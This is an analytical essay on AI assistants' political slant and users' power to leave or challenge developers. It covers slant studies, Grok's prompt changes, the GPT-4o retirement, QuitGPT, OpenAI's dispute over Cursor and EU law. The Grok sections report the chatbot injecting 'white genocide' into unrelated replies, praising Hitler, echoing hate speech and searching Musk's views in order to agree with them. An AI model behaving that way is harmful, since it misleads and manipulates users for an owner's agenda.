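Political slant is harder to notice than flattery, and to measure it, researchers must first decide what an unslanted answer looks like. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* describes a June 2026 test in which *The Washington Post* gave several models political questions to answer in 30 words each. A reporter noted whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. Under this test, an answer is neutral if it presents both sides.

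The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 offered only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 70%. Even Grok and Arya, a chatbot that the company Gab markets as conservative, leaned left more often than right. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers, which shows that the word limit, though tight, left enough room for a second point of view.

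An answer that gave equal space to a well-supported claim and a refuted one would count as neutral under the *Post*'s test. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) assesses Grokipedia, xAI's AI-generated encyclopedia, using a stricter definition based on Wikipedia's rule. Under that definition, a neutral article must present significant viewpoints in proportion and avoid exaggerating fringe views, so giving claims equal space can be a form of slant.

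In a study described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected answers to 30 political questions from 24 models and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the answers for slant. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. The ratings measure perceived slant, which matters for whether users trust an assistant. But people often miss a slant they agree with, as the experiments with biased writing assistants found, and a true statement can seem slanted to someone who dislikes it.

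Researchers also disagree about how to treat a model that won't answer. When Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave seven chatbots political quizzes, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses an AI judge to place each answer on a scale from a left-wing sample answer to a right-wing one, and treats the midpoint as "balanced". The judge scores helpfulness separately, so that a model can't do well by giving noncommittal answers.

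Chen and Elderson Nosti (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, avoid defining neutrality by comparing the votes that models predict with how parties actually voted in parliament, which shows which parties a model resembles. In Denmark, Stephanie Brandl and her colleagues gave models a questionnaire written for candidates in the 2022 general election and placed the models in the centre or left of it. They also found that all the most popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties when asked whom to vote for (University of Copenhagen, *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice*, 2026).

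The measures differ, but most of the results show a slant to the left of centre. They also suggest that the models are similar, so someone who left ChatGPT for DeepSeek because of ChatGPT's politics would apparently find much the same slant there. If the slant comes from shared training text, no company may have chosen it, which is the situation Jørgensen worries about, where nobody in particular holds the power. But Gemini's results suggest that a developer can change the slant, so leaving it in place is also a decision.

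A model's score may also depend on how researchers ask the questions. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) sets out to test whether models' positions on the Political Compass, a popular online quiz, stay the same when the language, wording or answer format changes. If the positions change, a single score is a poor description of what users get. Even if a model's answers have a stable slant, it takes experiments to find out whether readers adopt it.

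### The changes to Grok's instructions

Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to people's posts on the social network X. Its system prompt changed repeatedly in 2025, sometimes after Musk had complained about an answer. *The New York Times* tested the effect by asking Grok 41 questions from a political survey under different versions of the prompt, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By 11 July, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The instructions therefore had a strong effect on Grok's answers, but not always in the direction Musk seems to have wanted.

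One question was whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016. Under its May instructions, Grok declined to say. In June a user on X objected when Grok said that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier, a claim that several studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. By 6 July its instructions told it to give "politically incorrect" answers, and it now said that the left was associated with more violent incidents. WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that on another occasion Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk said he would fix that by morning, and the answer became low fertility rates, one of his own concerns.

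A business version of Grok that ran without these instructions gave much more neutral answers to the same 41 questions, so the wording of the instructions seems to explain most of the difference. xAI has said that Grok is committed to political neutrality, and its admissions in 2025 were about specific failures.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed Grok's prompt on X to make it give a particular response on a political topic. For a few hours, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes how the person running a baseball podcast's account was among those who noticed, after asking about a player's statistics. Someone then deleted many of the replies, and xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement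 Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that broke its internal policies. It had given the same explanation for an incident in February, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) points out. It didn't say who was responsible, but admitted that the change had bypassed its review process, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*. Gonzales, writing for eWeek, lists what the company promised: to publish the prompts, review changes more strictly and monitor Grok around the clock.

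A worse failure came in July, when Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI apologised and said an update had accidentally brought back old instructions, which were live for 16 hours before the company switched the chatbot off. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduces the lines xAI blamed. One described Grok as unafraid to offend "people who are politically correct", and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI said these lines led Grok to put being engaging ahead of its core values and to reinforce whatever views were already in the thread, including hate speech. The Decoder blames the newer "politically incorrect" instruction, which xAI withdrew after the incident and brought back on 15 July.

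xAI admitted to one more problem that month, which Willison also records. When someone asked the new Grok 4 model "What do you think?", it reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said, so that it could agree with them. The company's account doesn't mention any instruction to do this. If the account is right, an owner's views can reach users without anyone deciding that they should, and a person who read every line of the published prompt wouldn't have found out.

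The changes to Grok's prompt also show how concentrated this kind of power can be. Retraining GPT-4o took a company's staff and several rounds of testing, but adding a few words to a prompt changed Grok's answers to everyone who used it on X. It isn't known how many users changed their minds about South Africa or political violence. Some had wanted less "woke" answers and were presumably pleased with the July instructions, but those who preferred the old answers got the new ones too.

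## Cases and market data on whether users can leave

People who disliked Grok's July answers could delete the app and install another. A developer can argue from this that nobody has to put up with an assistant they object to, and that a company that treats its users badly will lose them. Abandoned Footnotes (2011), a political theory blog, describes the idea behind this argument, common among liberals on the right, that a relationship is legitimate as long as it doesn't unduly close off the possibility of leaving. Liberals on the left usually want people to have more of a say instead.

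### Exit and voice

People who are unhappy with a shop, a school or a country can leave it or stay and press for change. The economist Albert Hirschman named these options exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Levine (2013) explains in *Hirschman on exit, voice, and loyalty* that loyalty makes people choose voice when they could do either.

A complaint has more force if it comes from somebody who might leave. But where leaving is easy, people may never get good at complaining, and the best critics may leave first. Hirschman's example, as retold in Wikipedia's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, is a declining school. The parents who care most about quality move their children elsewhere, so the school loses the people who could have told it exactly what was wrong. Hirschman thought a tight monopoly could be better in such cases because those parents would stay and complain. Similarly,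 if an AI assistant is oddly cautious about job resignations, the few users who notice may switch to a rival, leaving the developer with users who see nothing wrong.

Other writers are more hopeful about exit. The political theorist Robert Taylor argues in *Exit Left* that the freedom to leave can protect people from domination, which republicans have usually relied on laws and votes to prevent. Suppose the woman who asked about her job could switch to an equally good assistant tonight without expense or effort. Her developer would lose her if it began to steer her for its own ends, so it couldn't interfere with her at will. She wouldn't have to trust its intentions, and she might never need to switch, because the threat of leaving would be enough. Pettit also thinks that markets can reduce domination. Spitz (2017), in *Les impasses du républicanisme de marché*, says that Taylor and Pettit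 share the same basic idea of freedom, though his title calls market republicanism a dead end.

But the threat to leave has to be credible. There must be a rival that differs in the way the user cares about, switching must leave her better off than staying, and enough people must be willing to go for the company to notice. Users also have to know what they would be leaving, which is a serious problem when they are being influenced in ways most people don't detect.

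A limited ability to leave may even be worse than none. The article *Taking Voice Seriously*, written for the fiftieth anniversary of Hirschman's book, argues that leaders respond to unhappy members when leaving is easy or impossible, but less reliably when it is merely difficult. Presumably everyone complains when nobody can leave, whereas when leaving is difficult, the critics go and the rest are stuck. AI assistants seem to fall into this middle category.

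### How many people have moved

ChatGPT has real competitors, but estimates of its market share range from about 45% to over 80%, and they use different measures. Business Standard's *ChatGPT market share slips below 50% as Gemini, Claude gain ground* (2026) reports Sensor Tower's figures for monthly users, and Kantrowitz's *New Data* (2026) reports figures from Apptopia, another app-tracking firm. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) uses Similarweb's estimates of website visits. Statcounter counts the visits that chatbots send to other websites (TechRadar, *New figures claim ChatGPT usage at all-time low*, 2026), and Graphite estimates sessions (EconoTimes, *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions*, 2026).

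| What the firm measures | Date | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily US users of mobile apps (Apptopia) | January 2026 | 45.3% | 25.1% | not given |
| Monthly users (Sensor Tower) | May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Website visits, seven largest chatbots (Similarweb) | October 2026 | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% |
| Visits sent to other websites (Statcounter) | April 2026 | 76.85% | 9% | not given |
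| Web and app sessions, six chatbots (Graphite) | September 2026 | over 81% | not given | not given |

The two lowest figures for ChatGPT are based on the number of users, while the others are based on users' activity. Someone who opens Gemini once a month and ChatGPT ten times a day is one user of each, but she adds about 300 sessions to ChatGPT's monthly total and one to Gemini's. The session counts are probably more informative about who influences her.

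On Sensor Tower's count, ChatGPT's share fell from 65.3% in December 2024 to 52.8% a year later and 46.4% in May 2026. This looks like an exodus, but between December and May ChatGPT gained about 60 million monthly users. The published figures fit a simple division, in which each assistant's users are a share of all the assistants' users added together:

1.11 billion ChatGPT users ÷ 0.464 ≈ 2.39 billion

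662 million Gemini users ÷ 2.39 billion ≈ 27.7%

A person who uses two assistants appears twice in the 2.39 billion, so ChatGPT's share drops whenever one of its users also starts using Gemini, even if she uses ChatGPT as much as before. The falling share is good evidence that people have alternatives and try them, but weak evidence that they leave ChatGPT.

Apptopia's data suggest that more people are able to leave than before. Kantrowitz reports that 20% of chatbot users had at least two of the apps by the end of 2025, up from 5% two years earlier. These people can compare answers and would lose least by dropping one app. The other 80% had a single app, though some may have used a second assistant in a browser.

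Sensor Tower found that people increasingly switch between assistants depending on features, integrations and trust, according to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026). It also attributes Gemini's growth largely to its place in Google's other products, according to ETV Bharat's *ChatGPT's Market Share Dips Below 50% For First Time* (2026). Not all movement is therefore a judgement on the assistant a person already has, since someone may start using Gemini because it appears beside her email. She may also find it harder to leave Gemini later, because she would have to avoid it in an email service she wants to keep.

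### Whether the rivals are different

People who switch assistants may still be influenced in the same way, even if they get a different tone, price or set of features. In the political tests, ChatGPT and DeepSeek gave left-leaning answers at similar rates, while Gemini usually presented both sides, so a user who objected to the slant had at least one alternative. A user who objected to developers training on her chats by default had less choice in 2025, when all six of the large American developers seemed to do it.

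The difference that would matter to the woman is how assistants advise people who are thinking of resigning. If the leading five all put savings first, switching companies wouldn't change the advice she gets. She could check by asking several of them her question, which takes about ten minutes, though most people won't do that. Even then, she wouldn't learn much from one set of replies about how each assistant leans over a year.

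An open-weight model offers a more complete exit from a developer's control, because nobody else can update or retire a copy that runs on a user's own computer. The copy would still have whatever leanings its training gave it, so the user would escape only later changes. She would also need to install it and do without some of the connections to email and calendars that commercial products offer. Small models run on a good laptop, but the largest need hardware that few households own. Most people who want such a model will probably use it through a company's app, as DeepSeek's users do, and the company can then change it. In May, DeepSeek had 3.2% of the market that Sensor Tower tracks.

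### What a user leaves behind

Economists call the burden of moving to another service a switching cost. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) cites two earlier works on the subject. Chen and Hitt showed in 2002 that switching costs varied a good deal among online stockbrokers, even though they sold much the same thing. Barbara Engels argued in 2016 that people who can't take their data with them have less bargaining power when a service raises its price or gets worse.

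By December the woman has a year of conversations, some written preferences, an assistant's stored memory that includes her complaints about her manager, and perhaps an agent connected to her calendar. Some of this is easy to move to another assistant. She can retype her preferences, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic let users download their conversations. She can also ask her current assistant to list what it remembers about her and paste the list into the new one.

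A user will find it harder to take the system's inferences about her to another service than the data she provided, since she may never have seen what it inferred from her behaviour. European data protection law gives people a right to transfer the data they provided, but regulators don't extend this right to a company's inferences. She would also have to set up the new agent's permissions by hand and rebuild any routines that relied on the old one. Free plans let her try a rival for a week without paying, but a week isn't long enough to rebuild all this.

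Making memory easy to move would make leaving easier, but it could also carry the old assistant's influence into the new one. If twelve months of cautious advice have made a user more cautious, the list of memories she pastes into the new assistant may describe her as someone who values security, and it would then keep giving her the advice she was trying to get away from. She might do better to leave the list behind, though she'd have to explain herself all over again.

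Employees often can't choose which AI they use at work. In August 2025 a ChatGPT user complained of being "stuck on a teams account" without access to the model they relied on. A firm that pays for the software can switch suppliers, but its employees must use what it picks, and the developer loses no business over their dissatisfaction unless whoever signs the contract hears about it.

### GPT-4o: removed, restored and retired

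That complaint was part of the best-documented protest against a change to an assistant. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, by Wu's count. Within hours, thousands of people were posting petitions and protests, many under #keep4o. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged the complaints and brought the model back as an option. It was available to paying users, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026).

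*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. One person said the sudden loss of GPT-4o was a huge blow to a creative business. Another, who had named the assistant Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

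Lai uses Hirschman's distinction between exit and voice to explain why these people protested instead of leaving. ChatGPT was central to their work or study, and many thought of their companion as inseparable from the one model that OpenAI controlled, so moving to Claude or Gemini wouldn't have brought Rui back. Few of the posts talked about moving elsewhere. Selecting posts by hashtag probably exaggerates this pattern, since users who had quietly switched to Gemini had little reason to write #keep4o. The posts also came from only 381 accounts, so they can't show what most users thought.

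The way OpenAI made the change seems to have mattered as well as the loss itself. The language of rights appeared in 27.7% of posts that mentioned losing a choice, compared with 14.9% of other posts. It appeared in 51.6% of posts with strong words such as "forced", though there were only 31 of these. Grief was about equally common whether or not a post mentioned a lost choice. People were complaining about legitimacy in their own words. One wrote that choosing whom to talk to was a basic right.

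GPT-4o's return was only partial. In late September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models mid-conversation when the topic was sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had selected. Users who had won GPT-4o back could therefore lose it in the conversations many of them wanted it for. OpenAI then retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice and despite renewed protest. Four days later, it also withdrew the version that let programmers use the same model outside ChatGPT. In August, the newest fixed copy still available to programmers dated from November 2024.

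The protest won users about six more months with the model and a short warning before its removal. Wu summarises research on software that other programs depend on, which recommends announcing that a component is going, telling people what can replace it, and only then removing it. These are roughly the steps OpenAI left out the first time. The problem recurs because models are retired quickly. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 would leave ChatGPT in October 2026, so even a user who picks her model carefully can't count on keeping it.

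OpenAI had a reason to retire GPT-4o, since it listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, and suggests that users protested out of grief rather than a rational assessment of what they had lost. This complicates Hirschman's scheme, in which loyalty makes people stand up to an institution, because the developer's own product may have created the loyalty.

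The protesters may still have been right. The creative business that lost its tool had an ordinary commercial grievance. In 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026, Wu also found arguments about whether the replacement was adequate and the decision reasonable. A user can be unwisely attached to a model and still be right that two weeks is too little notice. If OpenAI removed the model for users' own good, it needed the kind of justification Lange demands for such changes, and many users didn't think they had received one.

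### QuitGPT and advertising

The largest organised attempt by users to leave an AI service was a campaign called QuitGPT. It began in January 2026, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (2026). It took off at the end of February, when OpenAI made a deal with the US Department of War. Anthropic had refused to let the department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that weekend Claude became the top app in the US Apple App Store. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% on Saturday 28 February compared with the day before.

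A 295% rise means almost four times as many people deleted the app as on Friday. The figure doesn't show what share of users they were, and a person can delete the app but keep the account. Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026) gives year-over-year comparisons, also from Sensor Tower. Uninstalls were 413% higher in March than in March 2025, and 132% higher in April than in April 2025. ChatGPT had gained many users in that year, so some increase was likely anyway. The campaign's own figures are even harder to interpret. According to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT*, the 1.5 million people the campaign claimed had "taken action" included those who had only shared a message.

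ChatGPT's monthly users rose over the same spring, from 1.05 billion in December to 1.11 billion in May, while Claude's rose from 60 million to 245 million. The boycott seems to have helped Claude more than it hurt ChatGPT, though Similarweb cautioned that other factors may have contributed to Claude's downloads. TechRadar described Claude's spike as cooling by April. If so, it recovered, since Claude's website visits grew by 24% in October alone.

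Altman later called the contract "opportunistic and sloppy", so the campaign was at least embarrassing. It also shows that many people will switch assistants over a company's values as well as features. But the contract was in the news and easy to understand, unlike a slight change in how ChatGPT talks about resigning from a job.

Most users don't pay, which weakens their threat to leave. In an online discussion titled *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*, one participant wondered whether quitting the free version would help or harm OpenAI. OpenAI would save the cost of answering, but investors might lose confidence if user numbers fell.

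Advertising gives OpenAI more to lose when a free user leaves, because a user who sees advertisements brings in money. The company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and Sensor Tower estimates that by May it was showing them to about 17% of daily users. Advertising also gives OpenAI more reason to keep users in the app, which is the conflict of interest that Lange worries about.

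The user totals show no comparable wave of departures after the advertisements were introduced. People may not mind them, as they don't in search engines. The gradual introduction may also have helped OpenAI. GPT-4o disappeared for most users at once, so they could all complain on the same day, whereas in May five out of six daily users hadn't yet seen an advertisement. The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* (2026) describes ChatGPT as "quietly" filling with them.

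### Cursor: a business that depended on OpenAI

Companies that build on a developer's models are users too, and they have lawyers and contracts. Cursor is a code editor that uses several companies' AI models. SpaceX, which also owns xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's maker in August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor. It proposed 12 November as the last day and ruled out providing any new models before then. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before.

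Cursor looked well placed to cope with losing OpenAI's models. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026), its co-founder Michael Truell wrote that they served only about 5% of its users' traffic, and that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". Programmers could pick another model from the same menu. Those who wanted OpenAI's could install Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, or connect their own paid access to Cursor, though Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) explains that this wouldn't work with autocomplete or background agents. Because Codex competes with Cursor, IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) calls access to models a competitive instrument. OpenAI's decision would have weakened a competitor even if its distrust of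 Musk was sincere.

On 12 November OpenAI extended the access without naming a new date. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had by then renamed the product Grok Build. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the deal keeps OpenAI's models in Grok Build, adds the more capable Astra, and includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use them. OpenAI hasn't explained why it changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats guesses from TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public.

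In this case OpenAI threatened to leave its customer, whereas discussions of exit usually imagine a customer leaving a supplier. OpenAI needs any one customer much less than most of its customers need it. Cursor had 76 days' notice, good substitutes and an owner rich enough to negotiate, while the people who used GPT-4o had two weeks' notice and could do little more than protest under a hashtag. The programmers who preferred OpenAI's models in Cursor kept them because two companies reached a deal in which the programmers had no part.

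### Giving way, and deciding when

OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days and dropped the Cursor cutoff within about three months. No court or regulator ordered either reversal, and OpenAI acted far faster than a legislature could have. A defender of the companies can fairly say that pressure works, that the threat of leaving can be effective even if few people leave, and that counting departures therefore misses most of its effect. OpenAI's share of monthly users fell over 2025, so it had good reason to care about unhappy customers when GPT-4o's users protested. Competitive pressure is less evident in the Cursor dispute, because ChatGPT's share of website visits had risen for four months before dipping slightly in October 2026, Momentic reports.

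But OpenAI also decided how long GPT-4o would stay, which conversations it would handle and when it would be retired. When users objected again in February, the company retired it anyway. If users' power to leave had prevented domination, refusing them the second time should have harmed OpenAI's business, and there is no sign of that in the user totals. The August protest seems to have succeeded more because OpenAI was willing to grant the request than because it feared losing users.

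Which reading is stronger probably depends on the matter in dispute. Competition puts real pressure on developers over price, speed, reliability and anything else that people can compare. It put some pressure on OpenAI over a model's personality and a military contract, both easy to see. None of the cases here involves users leaving an assistant because of the order in which it presents considerations, or because it is a little too careful about jobs, and users can't threaten to leave over something they haven't noticed.

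### The people who stay

Suppose the woman does notice and moves to an assistant that gives her a franker answer. That solves her own problem, at least until the next update. But the first developer still gives the cautious answer to everyone who stayed, and it has lost one of the few people who could have explained why that answer was a mistake.

In the invented election, where an assistant moved a net one in 100 of its 40 million users from candidate A to candidate B and overturned A's lead of 400,000 votes, one user's departure changes the expected margin by 0.02 of a vote. For A to win after all, the assistant's effect would have to fall below 400,000 votes:

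number of users × 0.01 × 2 < 400,000, so number of users < 20 million

Before polling day, more than half of the 40 million users would have to switch to assistants that didn't lean the same way. Even that wouldn't be enough if most of those who left were people the assistant would never have swayed. Despite its publicity, QuitGPT didn't stop ChatGPT's user total from growing. The 60 million voters who never used the assistant have nothing to leave, and could escape its effect on the result only by moving to another country.

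## Laws and company procedures for challenging a developer's decisions

People who can't escape an assistant's influence by leaving may still be able to challenge the company that controls it. Parking appeals illustrate what they need besides permission to complain. A driver who thinks a fine is unfair can read the rule on a sign and find the appeals address on the ticket. The council has to give her its reasons, an adjudicator who doesn't work for the council can overrule it, and she gets her money back if she wins. These protections depend on each other. An adjudicator can't do much for a driver who never learns the rule, and winning is pointless if the council can ignore the result.

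### A complaint about nuclear power

Suppose a retired teacher in Lyon thinks ChatGPT slants its answers on nuclear power. He has asked it about new reactors 40 times, in slightly different words, and saved the answers. Every sentence is accurate, but 31 of the answers give the risks before the benefits. He wants OpenAI to find out whether the answers are slanted and, if so, correct them. He may be wrong, because the risks may deserve to come first, and a good procedure would have to allow for that conclusion too.

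He can at least find a rule that covers his complaint almost exactly. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of an agenda, and counts selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints as steering. But he can't find out why the answers come out as they do. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* explains that its systems choose search results by factors such as relevance, recency and what the user seems to want, and that outside search providers influence the order of the extra sources in the sidebar. The slant could come from the search process, from training, or from an instruction that nobody outside the company has seen.

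He can contact OpenAI in several ways, but none is meant for this. He can press the thumbs-down button or use the support chat. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* also points European users to a form for reporting illegal content, but mentioning nuclear waste before carbon emissions isn't illegal. OpenAI's appeals process is for people whose own content or activity has led the company to act against them, for instance by closing an account.

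Even a complaint that fits the form may go unanswered. In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin, talked to ChatGPT about suicide and eating disorders, and tested the European reporting form. CCDH published the result as *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. Twenty reports from one invented account make a small test, but they concerned urgent subjects.

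OpenAI's procedures protect the teacher's access to the assistant better than they protect him from slanted answers. When he complains about a slant, OpenAI doesn't promise him reasons, and nobody outside the company will rule on the complaint or order a correction. OpenAI says that if it suspends his account, it may explain why and will reverse the suspension if his appeal succeeds, though OpenAI would still be judging its own decision.

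### Data protection rights

Article 21 of the General Data Protection Regulation lets a person object when a company uses his personal data on the basis of its legitimate interests. Developers claimed this basis for collecting data in the policies King and colleagues read. The company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that outweigh the person's interests. The teacher could object to OpenAI's use of his chats, but he couldn't use Article 21 to challenge what ChatGPT tells everyone about reactors, because that isn't his personal data. His objection would be stronger if ChatGPT had stored the fact that he votes Green and was tailoring its answers to suit him.

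Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the automatic refusal of a loan. Such decisions are allowed if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Where a company relies on contract or consent, the person can still demand that a human intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

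The EU's Court of Justice read "decision" broadly in its 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit agency, holding that a credit score can itself count as a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. But answering the teacher's question about reactors isn't a decision about the teacher, nor is advising the woman to stay in her job a decision about her. Her employer would be making a decision about her if it let an assistant choose whom to dismiss.

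People can complain to a regulator if they think a developer has violated these rights. *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, describes a complaint about OpenAI that someone made to the Dutch data protection authority. The Irish commission handled the case, and the complainant withdrew the complaint after an amicable settlement. So an independent public body can help a single user get an answer from a developer, but only if the complaint is about personal data.

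### Appeals against platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates services that carry or organise other people's content. Article 20 requires online platforms to let users complain about decisions such as removing a post or suspending an account. Users have at least six months to complain, and platforms must handle complaints diligently and without arbitrariness, according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. Under Article 21, users can also take the dispute to a certified body outside the company, but the body's ruling doesn't bind the platform.

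The legal journal eucrim reports that users have exercised these rights to contest 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own procedures, and that the platforms overturned about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. In the second half of 2025, the largest services fully or partly reversed their decisions in 17.7 million of the 45.3 million complaints they ruled on, or 39.1%, according to Kieran Maynard's *DSA appeals*. This count excludes companies that didn't disclose outcomes, including Google Search, which logged 17.8 million complaints.

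A high reversal rate probably means both that appeals work and that the first decisions were careless. The rate may also be high because people with weak cases don't bother to appeal. Still, millions of users got back something they had lost, without hiring a lawyer or leaving the service.

Fewer people go on to appeal to an outside body. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube.

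| Appeals Centre Europe, April 2025 to March 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Disputes received | over 24,000 |
| Disputes within its remit | over 12,000 |
| Disputes decided | over 10,000 |
| Disputes in which it could review the content itself | nearly 3,000 |

Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could see the content. RTÉ's *Increase in complaints to Dublin-based social media appeals body* reports that it could do so in fewer than a third of the cases it decided. The article also reports that an earlier batch of 1,500 rulings went against the platforms over three-quarters of the time. This was partly because some platforms hadn't handed over the content. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act* discusses these earlier rulings. An independent judge needs evidence that only the company holds,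 and this would be a bigger problem in a dispute over a model's training than in one over a deleted photograph.

The Centre started with a grant from the trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board, so critics could question its independence from Meta. Its rulings at least don't suggest it is reluctant to disagree with platforms.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission brought an AI assistant under the strictest part of the Digital Services Act for the first time. The Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* classifies ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category for search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT's search function averaged 185.6 million in the six months to September 2026, up from 120.4 million a year earlier.

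This doesn't give the teacher a right to appeal. Prighter's copy of the act lists Articles 20 and 21 among the duties of online platforms, but the Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine. OpenAI does accept some complaints under Article 20, but its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says they concern "certain moderation decisions".

Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT is also partly a platform. Paying users can publish custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and documents, for others to find and use. If the teacher published one about energy policy and OpenAI removed it, his case would resemble that of someone whose video YouTube had deleted. But Lorente and Gardhouse accept that the model's answers don't meet the legal definition of hosted content, because users don't provide them. Even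 their broad reading of the act therefore wouldn't cover the teacher's actual complaint.

The Commission also hasn't settled whether the designation covers ordinary chat, in which ChatGPT answers without searching the web (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). Vermeulen and Lemoine think one could argue that chat is a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess along with those of search. According to a 2025 figure that Lorente and Gardhouse cite, ChatGPT searched the web in response to 46% of queries. The choice to search is often automatic, so the same question about reactors might clearly fall under the new duties one time and only arguably the next.

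The designation still matters to him indirectly. By January 2027 OpenAI must start assessing and reducing the risks that its service creates for elections, fundamental rights and people's wellbeing. It must also undergo independent audits every year. The maximum fine for breaking the rules is 6% of worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*. Vetted researchers can request internal data, and the research group AlgorithmWatch is already using that right to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites.

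A university team could therefore ask how ChatGPT selects and ranks sources on nuclear power, and the Commission could act on what the team found. The law can address influence on public opinion here, but only if researchers or officials decide to investigate, which the teacher can request but not require.

Auditors may also struggle to say which rule an answer followed. Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA* quotes the legal scholar Joan Barata, who observes that a chatbot's developer builds some content policies into the technology without formulating them as rules.

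### The AI Act and two California bills

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban, in Article 5, can apply to an assistant's ordinary answers, but only if the techniques appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to. Putting risks before benefits in an answer almost certainly doesn't meet that standard. The ban mostly covers conduct that goes beyond residual influence. Anyone can complain to the national authority, which must take complaints into account but doesn't have to rule on each one.

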